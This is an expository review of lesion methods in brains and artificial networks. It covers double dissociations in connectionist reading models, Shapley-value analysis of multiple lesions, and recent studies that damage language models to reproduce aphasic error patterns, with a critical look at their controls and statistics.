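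Some positions do matter. A layer can't change places with another layer, because each works on what the previous ones have computed. In an image network, the place in the picture that a unit responds to is also fixed, although the filters can be in any order. Units with a shared function can be concentrated at a certain depth, as the language-selective units of AlKhamissi and colleagues were. But they can also be spread out. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 grammar-related units scattered through the 32 layers of a language model, about 1.1% of the total. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the next word in 41% of cases, compared with 4% for random units. (A changed category isn't always a mistake, since either a noun or an adjective can follow "the".)

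### Why nearness matters in a brain

A connection in a computer uses the same resources whichever two units it joins. In a brain, a longer axon takes up more space, uses more energy and usually takes longer to deliver its signal. Placing neurons that communicate a lot close together therefore saves space, energy and usually time.

Imagine six neurons in a row, one millimetre apart. Three belong to group A and three to group B, and each neuron connects to the other two in its group. In the order AAABBB, each group needs 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 millimetres of wiring, or 8 in total. In the order ABABAB, each group needs 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 millimetres, or 16 in total, which is twice as much wiring for the same connections.

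Neurons with similar preferences don't always cluster. In a cat's visual cortex, neighbouring neurons mostly prefer edges at similar angles. Ohki and colleagues (2005) found that neurons with different preferences were mixed together in a rat's visual cortex, although many were strongly selective.

The difference matters for lesion studies because most natural brain damage affects a continuous patch of tissue. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 units in a layer serve face recognition. A lesion that removes 100 neighbouring units will destroy about one of them if they are scattered, but could destroy them all if they lie together. The loss of one ability after a small stroke is therefore evidence that neurons or fibres important for that ability lie close together. Ablating selected units in a language model gives no such evidence.

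### Networks with a spatial layout

Researchers can give an artificial network a meaningful layout by assigning each unit a position and penalising long connections during training. David Plaut did this in 2002 with a small network that recognised objects by sight or touch and responded by naming them or gesturing how to use them. A sheet of units between the inputs and outputs represented meaning. Because of this penalty, units near the naming output became more involved in naming, and units near the visual input more involved in vision, with gradual transitions between them.

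Plaut then damaged the connections from the visual input to the part of the sheet nearest the naming output. The network became bad at naming objects it saw, but it could still gesture their use fairly well, and name objects by touch. Patients with a rare condition called optic aphasia show this combination. The network produced it with a single store of meaning in which position mattered, whereas some neuropsychologists had explained it by proposing separate stores for different senses.

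Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022) applied a similar wiring penalty to a network that recognised faces, objects and scenes. Its later layers developed patches of units selective for each category. Removing a circular area centred on one patch impaired recognition of that patch's preferred category most, but also somewhat impaired recognition of the other two. The patches were therefore specialised for their preferred categories but not exclusive to them.

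Another approach is to reward neighbouring units directly for responding in similar ways. Margalit and colleagues (2024) trained image networks this way and obtained patches of units that respond to categories such as faces. In an earlier layer, they also found smooth maps of edge angle like those in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. The arrangement reduced the length of wiring that a physical version of the network would need, although the training did not reward shorter wiring.

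In these networks, a preference for short connections or for similar neighbours is enough to gather selective units into patches. The brain's patches may not have arisen for the same reason, since growth in the womb and early experience also shape the cortex. Dobs and colleagues trained a network with neither preference, and it still developed separate systems for faces and objects, so specialisation does not depend on a spatial layout.

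## What does a selective deficit prove?

Dobs and colleagues could damage the same network repeatedly before concluding that it handled faces and objects separately. Neuropsychologists depend on the patients they happen to meet, whose injuries nobody can undo. They have relied mainly on the double dissociation to develop a theory of the healthy mind from these patients.

### From two patients to two modules

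English has regular words such as "mint", irregular words such as "pint", and made-up words such as "wint" that most readers can pronounce at first sight. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) describes two patients who had lost different parts of the ability to read aloud. KT read every regular word and made-up word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. The classical explanation is that reading uses two modules, meaning parts of the mind that each do one job. One applies spelling rules and the other looks up whole words. On this account, KT had lost the use of the look-up module and WB the use of the rule module.

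Two selective deficits in opposite directions are not always enough for this argument. Suppose that two tasks draw on one shared resource, such as attention, and that two patients have lost different amounts of it:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with mild damage | 90% | 70% |
| Patient with severe damage | 20% | 50% |

The mildly affected patient does worse on task 2 than on task 1, and the severely affected patient shows the reverse, but only one resource is damaged. Performance on task 1 holds up well under mild damage and then falls quickly as the damage increases. Ruling out a single-resource explanation requires each patient to outperform the other on one of the tasks. A single resource cannot produce that pattern if having more of it never makes performance worse, because the patient with more would do at least as well on both tasks.

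The most defensible conclusion from a double dissociation is that each task uses some part that the other does not, though the two may share much of their machinery (Bullinaria and Chater, 1993, *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*). The double dissociation between short-term and long-term memory, for example, would be consistent with a huge number of modules that serve both, plus one extra module for each.

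Even this is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how well other explanations can be ruled out. In the visual cortex, for example, one injury can blind a person to the centre of the visual field and another to its edges, even though the cortex maps the field continuously, without separate modules for the two. Artificial networks allow a more general test because researchers know how they built them.

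### A network that reads 40 words

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, make a strange mixture of errors. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) gives examples from several patients. Some errors are semantic, such as reading RIVER as "ocean", some are visual, such as reading SCANDAL as "sandals", and some are both, such as reading SHIRT as "skirt". Almost every patient who makes semantic errors also makes visual ones. Most earlier theories explained this by proposing injuries at several points on the route from print to meaning.

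In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice showed that a single injury could be enough. They trained a network to produce the meanings of 40 short words, eight from each of five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. Each of its 28 input units stood for a particular letter in a particular position. The input units fed 40 intermediate units, which fed 68 units for features of meaning, such as "has legs" or "made of metal". A typical word had about 15 of these features.

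The meaning units also exchanged signals with 60 "clean-up" units, and some meaning units exchanged signals with one another. Because of these loops, the network produced its answer over several steps, updating all its units seven times for each word. Training adjusted the weights so that the right features were active by the last three updates. After about 1,000 passes through the 40 words, every feature was within 0.1 of its correct value.

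The loops gave the network attractors, which are patterns of activation that a network moves towards and then stays in. The starting patterns that lead to an attractor make up its basin of attraction. The letters of CAT might at first activate most of the features of a cat and a few wrong ones. Over the next few updates, the clean-up units would activate the missing features and suppress the wrong ones.

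Networks tend to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, which makes reading difficult because words like CAT and COT look alike but mean very different things. Attractors solve this problem because the two words can produce similar starting patterns and still lead to different meanings, as long as each pattern falls inside the right basin.

### One lesion, two kinds of error

Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights, and tested all 40 words after each lesion. The damaged network rarely produced a word's exact meaning. They accepted its output as a word if the cosine between the output and the word's true meaning was above 0.8 (a cosine of 1 means the two patterns have the same proportions) and at least 0.05 higher than for any other word. Otherwise they recorded no answer.

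An answer of "cot" for CAT counted as a visual error because the words share letters. "Dog" was a semantic error, "rat" was both, and "mug" was neither. Random answers would include some of each type, since 36% of word pairs shared a letter, 18% shared a category and 6% shared both. But every type of lesion except one produced visual, semantic and mixed errors more often than chance would predict. The exception was damage to the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, which the network tolerated best.

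The location of the damage affected only the proportions of the error types. Lesions near the letter units caused more visual errors, and lesions near the meaning units caused more semantic ones. Even damage confined to the clean-up loop, which receives no direct input from the letter units, caused more visual errors than expected by chance.

This happens because damage to the clean-up loop moves the boundaries between the attractors' basins. The starting pattern for CAT may be unchanged, but it can now lie inside the basin for "cot", because the two words have similar starting patterns. It can also end up at "dog", whose meaning is close to that of "cat". Damage nearer the letters moves the starting pattern instead, with similar results. Visual errors in this network are therefore not proof of a visual injury.

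A damaged network could retain some information about a word's meaning even when it gave no answer. After Hinton and Shallice removed all the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, their network read 40% of the words correctly. When it gave no answer, its output was still closest to the correct category 92% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

To test whether these results depended on details of the network, Plaut and Shallice tried different wiring, added a second network that turned meanings into speech sounds, and used another learning method. The mixture of errors persisted as long as attractors still operated beyond the damage. Single lesions also produced two-step errors, like one patient's reading of SYMPATHY as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony". Researchers had generally assumed that such errors required two separate lesions.

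The account does not fit every patient. Plaut and Shallice mention three people who made semantic errors in reading but few or no visual ones. Their injuries may have affected the stage that produces speech. But damaging that stage in the networks caused the usual mixture of errors, so the location of the damage alone does not explain these patients' errors.

When Hinton and Shallice damaged the connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units in their original network, it still read 75% of the food words correctly but no more than 34% of any other category. In a patient, this would look like evidence of a separate system for foods. But no other lesion had this effect, and neither did the same lesion in a second network trained from different random starting weights. The advantage for food words was an accident of one training run. A striking deficit in one patient could also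 reflect something peculiar to that person's brain.

### Abstract and concrete words

Most people with deep dyslexia read concrete words, such as TABLE, better than abstract ones, such as JUSTICE. The patient PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words. Another patient, CAV, read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words. PW did better than CAV on concrete words and worse on abstract ones, so damage to a single resource cannot explain the difference between them.

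Plaut and Shallice reproduced both deficits with a network in which concrete and abstract words shared every part. They gave concrete words many more features of meaning than abstract ones. Damage to the direct path from letters to meaning mostly impaired abstract words, as in PW. Severe damage to the clean-up path mostly impaired concrete words, as in CAV. An abstract word has too few features for the clean-up units to help much, so the direct path must get most of them right. A concrete word depends more on the clean-up units to complete its many features.

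David Plaut examined this result further in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). A later paper, *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, reports that damage to either path could produce either deficit. Some damaged networks were worse at abstract words and others at concrete ones, and the difference could depend on which connections the random lesion removed. The later paper also tested a simpler network with less scope for separate modules, and double dissociations appeared there too. Damage to this network's attractors tended to impair concrete words, which suggests that a partial division of labour had developed during training.

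This matters because the classical argument needs only one patient of each kind. If 100 patients had lesions in the same path, 95 might read abstract words worse and 5 might read concrete words worse. A researcher who compared the most extreme patient from each group would then find a double dissociation, although all the lesions were in the same place. The real evidence was similarly lopsided, since in 1993 Plaut and Shallice knew of only one patient, CAV, who read abstract words better.

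### Too few units?

Bullinaria and Chater suspected that many double dissociations in artificial networks arose because the networks were too small. They demonstrated the problem with a network of 8 input units, 16 hidden units and 8 output units. It had to copy eight binary digits, but if the first four were all 1 or all 0, it had to reverse the last three. Of the 256 possible inputs, 224 followed the simple copying rule and 32 were exceptions. These were some of the strongest dissociations they found:

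| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| All weights scaled down | 0% | 96.9% |
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50% |
| A different hidden unit removed | 50% | 25% |
| One connection removed | 0.4% | 50% |
| A different connection removed | 41.5% | 0% |

Removing one connection ruined half of the exceptions and spared the rule almost completely, while removing a different connection did the reverse. Yet the network had no module for either. A few units and connections simply had an outsized influence on the output, even though the network had twice as many hidden units as the task required.

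Bullinaria and Chater reported in 1995 that damage to larger networks no longer harmed the rule more than the exceptions. Bullinaria later showed why by comparing networks with 30 and 100 hidden units. An output unit adds up contributions from all the hidden units, some positive and some negative. If a total of 4 is made up of one contribution of 7 and others that sum to −3, removing the 7 changes the sign of the total. Many single contributions exceeded the total in the smaller network, but very few did in the larger one. He concluded that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units for lesions to give reliable results.

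In a sufficiently large network, damage tends to affect exceptions first because regular words help one another during training. Bullinaria took a partly trained reading network and gave it extra practice on single words. Practice on "dint" improved its reading of "tint", because the two words need similar weights, while practice on "pint" made its reading of "tint" worse. Regular words therefore end up with a larger margin of safety. Suppose the total for a regular word is 8, the total for an exception is 4, and a correct answer needs at least 2.2. If damage reduces every total by the same proportion, the regular word cannot fail first. A 60% reduction, for example, leaves 3.2 for the regular word and 1.6 for the exception, so only the exception fails.

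A single large network can therefore reproduce KT's trouble with irregular words. Bullinaria and Chater's work suggests that it can't also reproduce WB's trouble with made-up words, so the double dissociation in reading remains evidence against a single network of this kind.

In his 2005 chapter, Bullinaria reported an exception to his own conclusion. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items. When each irregular item was presented about 30 times as often as each regular one, slight damage mostly affected the regular items and heavy damage mostly affected the irregular ones. By combining certain amounts of damage to units and to connections, he obtained a double dissociation in which each damaged network outperformed the other on one kind of item.

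This result took careful tuning to produce, but English has a similar imbalance. Its irregular words tend to be common, because rare ones become regular or drop out of the language. A researcher who compares irregular words with regular ones may therefore be comparing common words with rare ones. As Guest and colleagues found with animals and artefacts, a selective deficit can depend as much on what a network learned as on how it is organised.

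Recovery also complicates the interpretation of a deficit, because doctors often test patients who have already improved. Bullinaria and Chater found that retraining a small damaged network could create, remove or reverse a dissociation. Networks with plenty of spare units recovered completely, and the dissociations disappeared.

### What a double dissociation still shows

Bullinaria sees no real conflict between his results and Plaut's. Reading the two kinds of word depends to different degrees on the direct path and the clean-up path, and he thinks the remaining dispute is about whether to call these paths modules. He seems right about the contrast between the paths. The finding that damage to the same path can cause either deficit is less secure, because each hidden and clean-up layer in Plaut's network had only ten units, so a few influential units might explain it.

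Testolin and Zorzi (2016), in *Probabilistic Models and Generative Neural Networks*, make a broader complaint about the "toy" networks of this period, which usually had one hidden layer and could not handle the materials that researchers use with patients. Large networks avoid that limitation, and researchers now treat even large language models as patients. But size does not guarantee that every unit has a small influence, as the three critical units in Qwen2.5-72B show. (Losing those units disabled the model completely, so it is not an example of a selective deficit.)

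A double dissociation in which each patient outperforms the other on one of the two tasks is still good evidence that the injuries affected things the tasks rely on to different degrees. It does not show that any part of the system serves only one task. Both Dobs's and Plaut's networks produced double dissociations, although Dobs's had developed largely separate sets of filters for faces and objects, while abstract and concrete words shared every part of Plaut's. Researchers need evidence from many lesions of different sizes and in different places to tell such cases apart.

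Chater likewise concludes that double dissociations can't serve as a general method for discovering modules. He adds that a single dissociation can be powerful evidence against a whole class of theories if none of them can reproduce it. Patients like WB, who can read real words but not made-up ones, are a problem for some network models of reading whether or not patients with the opposite deficit exist.

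### The Donkey Kong transistor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the lesion method on a machine that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. They disabled each transistor in turn to see whether the processor could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nearly half of the lesions had no effect, and about as many stopped all three games. But some stopped only one game, which might suggest that the chip had transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

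Disabling certain transistors in a microprocessor stopped only the game Donkey Kong, but Jonas and Kording called such findings "grossly misleading", as Fakhar and Hilgetag recount. The transistors were not specific to the game, because they carried out simple operations that any program could use. If only Donkey Kong happens to need one of these operations while it starts up, disabling a transistor involved in it will stop only that game. The lesion correctly shows that the game needs the transistor, but it gives the wrong idea of what the transistor does.

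Lesions might mislead researchers less in a brain than they did in this chip. Jonas and Kording acknowledged that brains are much slower than processors and do far more in parallel. The chip also has few spare parts, so losing one transistor can stop it, while a brain loses neurons all the time and keeps working. The chip is a general-purpose machine, and everything specific to a game is in the game's program. Evolution and learning have shaped the brain for particular tasks, so it is more reasonable to look for specialised parts there.

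The games were also poor tests because they differ in many ways, whereas neuropsychologists try to compare tasks that differ in only one. Jonas and Kording could have learned more from short programs that each relied on a single operation. If every program that added numbers had failed without a certain transistor, and every other program had worked, they would have been close to the truth in concluding that the transistor was for addition. The study shows that researchers can test every part of a system and still misunderstand it if they take the name of the failed task as a description of the missing part. It does not show that lesions are uninformative about brains.

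### Sharing the credit between parts

Removing one part at a time can also misrepresent how much each part matters. Suppose a system has two parts, A and B, and scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails. If either part is enough, removing only one leaves the score at 1 because the other takes over. Each part then seems to have no importance, although removing both makes the system fail. If the system needs both parts, removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0. Each then seems responsible for the whole score, and their importances add up to 2.

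The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this problem. It was designed for sharing out the proceeds of joint work fairly. To calculate it, start with every part removed, put the parts back one at a time, and record how much the score rises as each part returns. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

| Order of return | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
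|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A adds 1, B adds 0 | A adds 0, B adds 1 |
| B, then A | A adds 0, B adds 1 | A adds 1, B adds 0 |
| Average | ½ each | ½ each |

For *n* parts, let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the parts in the set *S* are working. The Shapley value of part *i* is

*φᵢ* = (1/*n*!) × the sum, over all *n*! orders, of [*v*(parts before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(parts before *i*)]

The values add up to the difference between the intact system's score and its score with every part removed. Two interchangeable parts get the same value, and a part that never affects the score gets zero. A part that usually lowers the score gets a negative value.

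The Shapley value still doesn't distinguish backups from partners, because A and B get ½ each in both cases. Researchers can tell the cases apart by subtracting the score with only A and the score with only B from the score with both, then adding the score with neither. If either part is enough, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If both are needed, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A negative result means the parts can replace each other, and a positive one means they depend on each other.

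A second lesion can restore a behavior that the first one abolished. In 1966 James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, and the cats stopped responding to objects on the opposite side. They began responding to those objects again after he damaged the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, on the side where the cortex was intact. The usual explanation is that this colliculus had been inhibiting its counterpart. Anyone who had studied only the first lesion would have concluded that the cats could not orient to those objects without the missing cortex. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that double dissociations have the same weakness, because each of the two lesions is considered alone.

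### Single and multiple lesions in one network

The network that Fakhar and Hilgetag tested on Space Invaders was well suited to comparing the two methods. An algorithm had evolved its wiring by keeping and recombining the versions that scored best, so nobody had designed its parts for particular jobs. It received 12 numbers describing the screen and chose among six actions. Its average score was 337, which fell to 175 when the researchers fed it noise and to 129 when they shuffled its weights.

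When the researchers silenced units one at a time, two input units seemed the most important. Silencing either of two other units improved the score, which suggests that those units normally hindered the network. Neuron 0 ranked first only when the researchers estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings. By this measure, the most harmful unit was an input unit that the single lesions had not identified, and it acted through its connection to neuron 0.

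Neuron 0's importance came mainly from its connection to itself. The researchers traced the network's most critical functions to connections through which two units inhibited themselves and each other. Cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more harm than silencing the whole unit, perhaps because without self-inhibition it sent the rest of the network a wrong signal rather than none. The researchers also found a few pairs in which silencing the second unit restored performance that silencing the first had disrupted, much as in Sprague's cats.

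The number of possible lesion combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. A system with 30 parts has more than a billion, so researchers have to sample them or treat large groups of units as single parts. The averages also include many severely damaged networks, because the parts are restored in random order and, on average, half of the others are still missing when a given part returns. A part's Shapley value therefore partly reflects what it does in states that the intact network never enters.

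In people, researchers cannot choose which combinations of brain areas are damaged. Stroke damage follows the blood vessels, so some pairs of areas are nearly always damaged together and others almost never are. For both kinds of pair, even a very large group of patients may not show whether one area can compensate for the loss of the other.

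## Do damaged language models make the errors of people with aphasia?

Hinton and Shallice built their network to imitate a reading disorder, but large language models were not built to imitate any disorder, so it would be more surprising if damage made them talk like people with aphasia. Several research groups tested this in 2025 and 2026. Some reported that the damaged models' errors closely matched those of patients, while others found that the models mostly made errors that patients don't.

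### Types of aphasia and how clinicians score them

People with Broca's aphasia understand others fairly well but speak slowly and with effort, in short phrases that leave out many grammatical words and endings. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense, and they understand others poorly. In conduction aphasia the main difficulty is repeating what someone else has said, and in anomic aphasia it is finding words. These labels are rough, and *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) warns that people with the same label can have quite different symptoms.

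The Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test, gives up to 20 points for spontaneous speech and up to 10 each for comprehension, repetition and naming. Doubling the total gives the Aphasia Quotient, which runs from 0 to 100, and a quotient below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The quotient measures the severity of aphasia, not its type. Someone with Broca's aphasia who scored 9 for speech, 8 for comprehension, 5 for repetition and 5 for naming would have a quotient of 54, as would someone with Wernicke's aphasia who scored 13, 4, 5 and 5.

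Clinicians can learn more about a patient's difficulty from the kinds of error the patient makes. In the Philadelphia Naming Test, a patient names 175 pictures and the examiner sorts the answers into seven categories:

| Answer to a picture of a butterfly | Category |
|---|---|
| "butterfly" | Correct |
| "moth" | Semantic error (related meaning) |
| "buttercup" | Formal error (a real word that sounds similar) |
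| "dragonfly" | Mixed error (related meaning and similar sound) |
| "table" | Unrelated error |
| "flitterfly" | Neologism (a made-up word) |
| Silence, a description or "I don't know" | No response |

### Damage aimed at one type of aphasia

In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2025), Chengcheng Wang and colleagues simulated aphasia in language models. They estimated how much each weight mattered for predicting stories told by healthy speakers, and set the most important 1% of the weights in a matrix to zero. They then compared the damaged model's story with transcripts from different groups of patients, and assigned the lesion to the group whose transcripts the story most resembled.

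One group will always be the closest, even if the model produces nonsense. The October 2026 study repeated the method on seven models and produced the intended kind of aphasia in only 2 of 42 attempts. The experts who read the output of such earlier methods called it "model scrambles", machine failures such as stray brackets and endless loops. But the test relied on a classifier that the October team had trained to recognise scrambles, so it may have favoured the team's own method.

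*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Yifan Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary transformer, OLMo, with a mixture-of-experts version, OLMoE. Each of OLMoE's 16 layers replaces the usual feed-forward network with 64 smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only eight of them.

The team trained one copy of each model on 313 samples of speech from people with Broca's aphasia and another on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's aphasia. They recorded which experts in OLMoE, and which units in OLMo, contributed most to learning each type of speech. Then they overwrote these parts with random weights, up to 2% of all experts or units (about 20 experts in OLMoE), and gave the models a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery.

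Targeted damage lowered the Aphasia Quotient more than random damage of the same size. The two kinds of damage also affected the answers differently. When asked "How are you today?", the intact model replied that it was fine. OLMoE still gave a sensible answer after random damage, but said only "Yes" after damage meant to mimic Broca's aphasia. After damage meant to mimic Wernicke's aphasia, OLMo replied, "You are not an AI model."

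Random damage is a weak control. The parts that contribute most to learning from patients' speech are probably important for language in general, so losing them should do more harm than losing random parts, even if they have nothing to do with aphasia. Selecting parts in the same way using transcripts of healthy speakers would have been a better control.

The evidence for two distinct types is also weak. In OLMo, both kinds of targeted damage eventually lowered the quotient by similar amounts. In OLMoE, damage aimed at Wernicke's aphasia lowered it faster, but this is a difference in severity. A separate classifier assigned 80 to 95% of the retrained copies' output to the intended type, but those copies had learned to imitate patients, and the classifier was not used on the damaged models. The intact models' quotients were also only 94.0 to 94.8, so losing less than a point could have been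 enough to classify them as aphasic.

### A damaged model for each patient

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, tried to match individual patients instead of types of aphasia. They gave the Philadelphia Naming Test to LLaVA 1.6, a successor to the picture model that Lu and colleagues damaged. The intact model named 158 of the 175 pictures correctly, and they used only these and scaled the results up to 175. They left the part that processes images undamaged, because people with aphasia can usually still recognise an object they cannot name.

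For each lesion, the team damaged one of the 40 blocks in the language part. They randomly chose between 10% and 100% of the block's units and multiplied each of those units' weights by a random number that averaged 1. Even the lowest noise level caused severe damage, changing the sign of about 18% of the affected weights. The highest level changed the sign of about 31%. Forty blocks, ten proportions of units and ten noise levels gave 4,000 settings. The team ran each setting with 50 random seeds, which determined the choice of units and the noise, producing 200,000 damaged models.

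For each of 278 people with aphasia after a stroke, researchers looked for the damaged model whose numbers of answers in the seven categories were most similar to the person's. A number matched if it was within a tolerance based on how much people's scores vary when they take the test twice. The researchers found a model that matched in at least six categories for 97.8% of the patients, and one that matched in all seven for 79.5%.

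### How much of the match comes from searching?

With 200,000 models to choose from, even a very unlikely match will probably turn up. Suppose a model has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of matching a certain patient. The chance of finding at least one match among 200,000 independent models is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The 200,000 models weren't independent, since neighbouring settings have similar effects, so this exaggerates the advantage of searching. But the results that Yang and colleagues report for smaller searches show that it mattered a great deal:

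| Models available for each patient | Patients matched in at least six categories |
|---|---|
| One chosen at random | 13.4% |
| Best of five chosen at random | 34.9% |
| Best of 4,000 settings with one seed (average over seeds) | 90.9% |
| Best of 4,000 settings and 50 seeds | 97.8% |

The team compared the models with invented profiles to test whether the models resembled patients in more than how often they made each type of error. The main paper describes these profiles as mixtures in which each category's count was drawn separately. They kept the models' error frequencies in each category, but not the tendency of some errors to occur together. The best of five invented profiles matched 25.8% of the patients, compared with 34.9% for the best of five real models. When a match required only five categories, the invented profiles did as well as the real models.

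The supplement describes the invented profiles differently, as random draws that also preserved the correlations between categories. Whichever description is right, the damaged models had a modest advantage of nine percentage points. The team did not report how many patients the invented profiles would match in a search of 200,000. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the 97.8% depends on real similarities between the models and the patients.

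More favourable evidence comes from the typical result across the 50 seeds, rather than the best one. With the best setting for each patient, the typical result still matched 55.8% of the patients in at least six categories, so the choice of block, proportion of units and noise level must have a fairly consistent effect on the errors. Yang and colleagues think that the choice of units accounts for the rest of the 97.8%, but chance could explain it too. They could test this by choosing a damaged model using half of the pictures and checking whether it also matched the patient on the other half.

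The tolerances were also wide, at about 15 answers for correct responses and 23 for neologisms. The patients produced 14 neologisms on average, so a model that never produced one would match the average patient in that category. Patients at the extremes are easy to match too, because slight damage leaves most answers correct and severe damage often leaves the model unable to answer.

### Words that only sound alike

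One category the models reproduced poorly was formal errors, such as "buttercup" for a butterfly. Averaged over the 40 blocks, these made up at most 3.5% of answers at any combination of noise and proportion. They peaked at about 8.4% in the block most prone to them, compared with about 38% in patients whose errors were mainly of this kind.

These patients made up about a quarter of the group, or roughly 68 people, yet only four of them were among the six patients the search failed to match. The rest could count as matched because the criterion allowed one category to be wrong. A damaged model could therefore count as a match for a patient while hardly ever making that patient's most common error.

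Yang and colleagues attribute the shortage of similar-sounding substitutions to how the model stores words. It learned from written text and doesn't organise its vocabulary by sound, so damage is unlikely to make it replace a word with one that merely sounds similar. A person who has trouble assembling the sounds of a word may easily say a similar one instead. Damage to the model more often produced neologisms, such as "sassd" for a tractor.

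Some of the neologisms resembled the target word, but fewer than the usual scoring rule suggests, since one shared sound can be enough to count. The team removed neologisms with obvious alternative explanations, and of the remaining ones that qualified as similar, only about 36% preserved at least half of the target's sounds. Neologisms resembled their targets less often as the noise increased.

### What damage does to longer texts

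Roll and colleagues also tested models on longer answers, because a one-word naming test can't show whether a model gets stuck in a loop or wanders off the subject. They damaged five models with about a billion parameters each, from three families. Each lesion zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix. The damaged models then answered 20 prompts that asked them, for example, to describe their first job or repeat a sentence.

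The team collected 112,426 answers, and an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each one for 21 symptoms from a test called the Text Aphasia Battery. Gemini also scored 6,000 transcripts of human speech, 1,000 from each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia. The two sets of answers looked very different:

| Symptom | Human transcripts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
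| Off-topic answers | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |

But much of the repetition was not caused by the lesions. When the prompts asked for connected text, symptoms in the category that includes loops, stock phrases and off-topic answers occurred at an average rate of 33.4% in damaged models and 32.3% in intact ones. The models always chose the most probable next token, and small models that do this often get stuck in loops. In one model with damaged feed-forward layers, the loops disappeared when the team made word choice more random and penalised repetition.

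Symptoms affecting meaning were also no more common in damaged models (4.3%) than in intact ones (4.4%). The average lesion was evidently too mild to produce many errors resembling aphasia. Many lesions removed only a quarter of one matrix or affected a late layer, while most of the human transcripts came from people with a diagnosed impairment. A fairer comparison would use only lesions that did a similar amount of harm.

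The way symptoms combined is better evidence of a difference between the models and people. In an earlier study, speech-language experts marked the symptoms in 306 human texts and 255 model texts. Fifty of the human texts fitted a rule for recognising one of the classical syndromes, but none of the model texts did. The rule is strict and excluded most of the human texts too, but at the human rate about 42 model texts would have fitted it, so chance can't explain the gap.

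Symptoms also tended to occur together more in people than in models. The team found at least a modest positive association for 33 pairs of symptoms in the human texts, compared with three in the model texts. In the larger set of answers that Gemini scored, the human and model patterns were somewhat similar, with a correlation of 0.37. It rose to 0.66 when the team excluded answers with repetition loops. Part of the difference between models and patients therefore comes from these loops, which have little to do with damage.

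### Controls and the AI scorer

In one of many checks on their results, Roll and colleagues compared only stories and other connected text, and the models still differed from people. In one model, removing the same number of weights at random did not shorten its answers or reduce its vocabulary as targeted lesions did.

They also replaced weights with the mean of their matrix instead of zero and found similar effects. This is only weak evidence that the choice of replacement value doesn't matter, because that mean is almost zero. When they used the mean of each row or column instead, the results agreed less well with those from zeroing. None of these tests is the same as replacing a unit's activation with its mean.

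Damage to attention layers and damage to feed-forward layers had slightly different effects. Feed-forward damage led to vaguer and more formulaic text, while attention damage was relatively more likely to disturb fluency and the form of words. The difference held up in most checks, but only as an average over many lesions. A program that used the symptoms to predict which kind of layer was damaged was right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

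The AI scorer adds another uncertainty. For the six symptoms that feed-forward damage increased most, its reliability in the validation with human experts ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A second AI scorer agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of its judgements, but high agreement is easy to achieve when symptoms are rare. If a symptom occurs in 3% of texts, a scorer that never reports it will be right 97% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement between the two AI scorers was as low as 0.07 for one symptom.

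In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, another AI judge identified only 23 of the 77 machine failures that experts classified as scrambles. An AI scorer may therefore describe a broken program in clinical terms when an expert would see no resemblance to a patient. The scorer also works from written text, which lacks the effort, rhythm and pronunciation that clinicians rely on. For these reasons, Roll and colleagues treat the symptoms as descriptions of text, not as diagnoses. The comparison based on the experts' marks doesn't use the AI scorer.

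### Attention heads that imitate a type of aphasia

The October 2026 study searched for lesions that produce a particular type of aphasia without scrambling the model's output. The team trained a classifier to distinguish normal speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, a combined class for conduction and anomic aphasia, and scrambled model output. It classified 83% of new transcripts correctly.

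Their search method, CLAMP, first switches off each attention head by itself and ranks the heads by how strongly the classifier then associates the model's answer with the target type. It then switches off more and more heads in that order until the classifier gives the target a probability above 50%, and restores any that didn't need to be switched off. The team applied it to 11 models on two tasks, retelling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. For each task, the target was Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or aphasia of any type.

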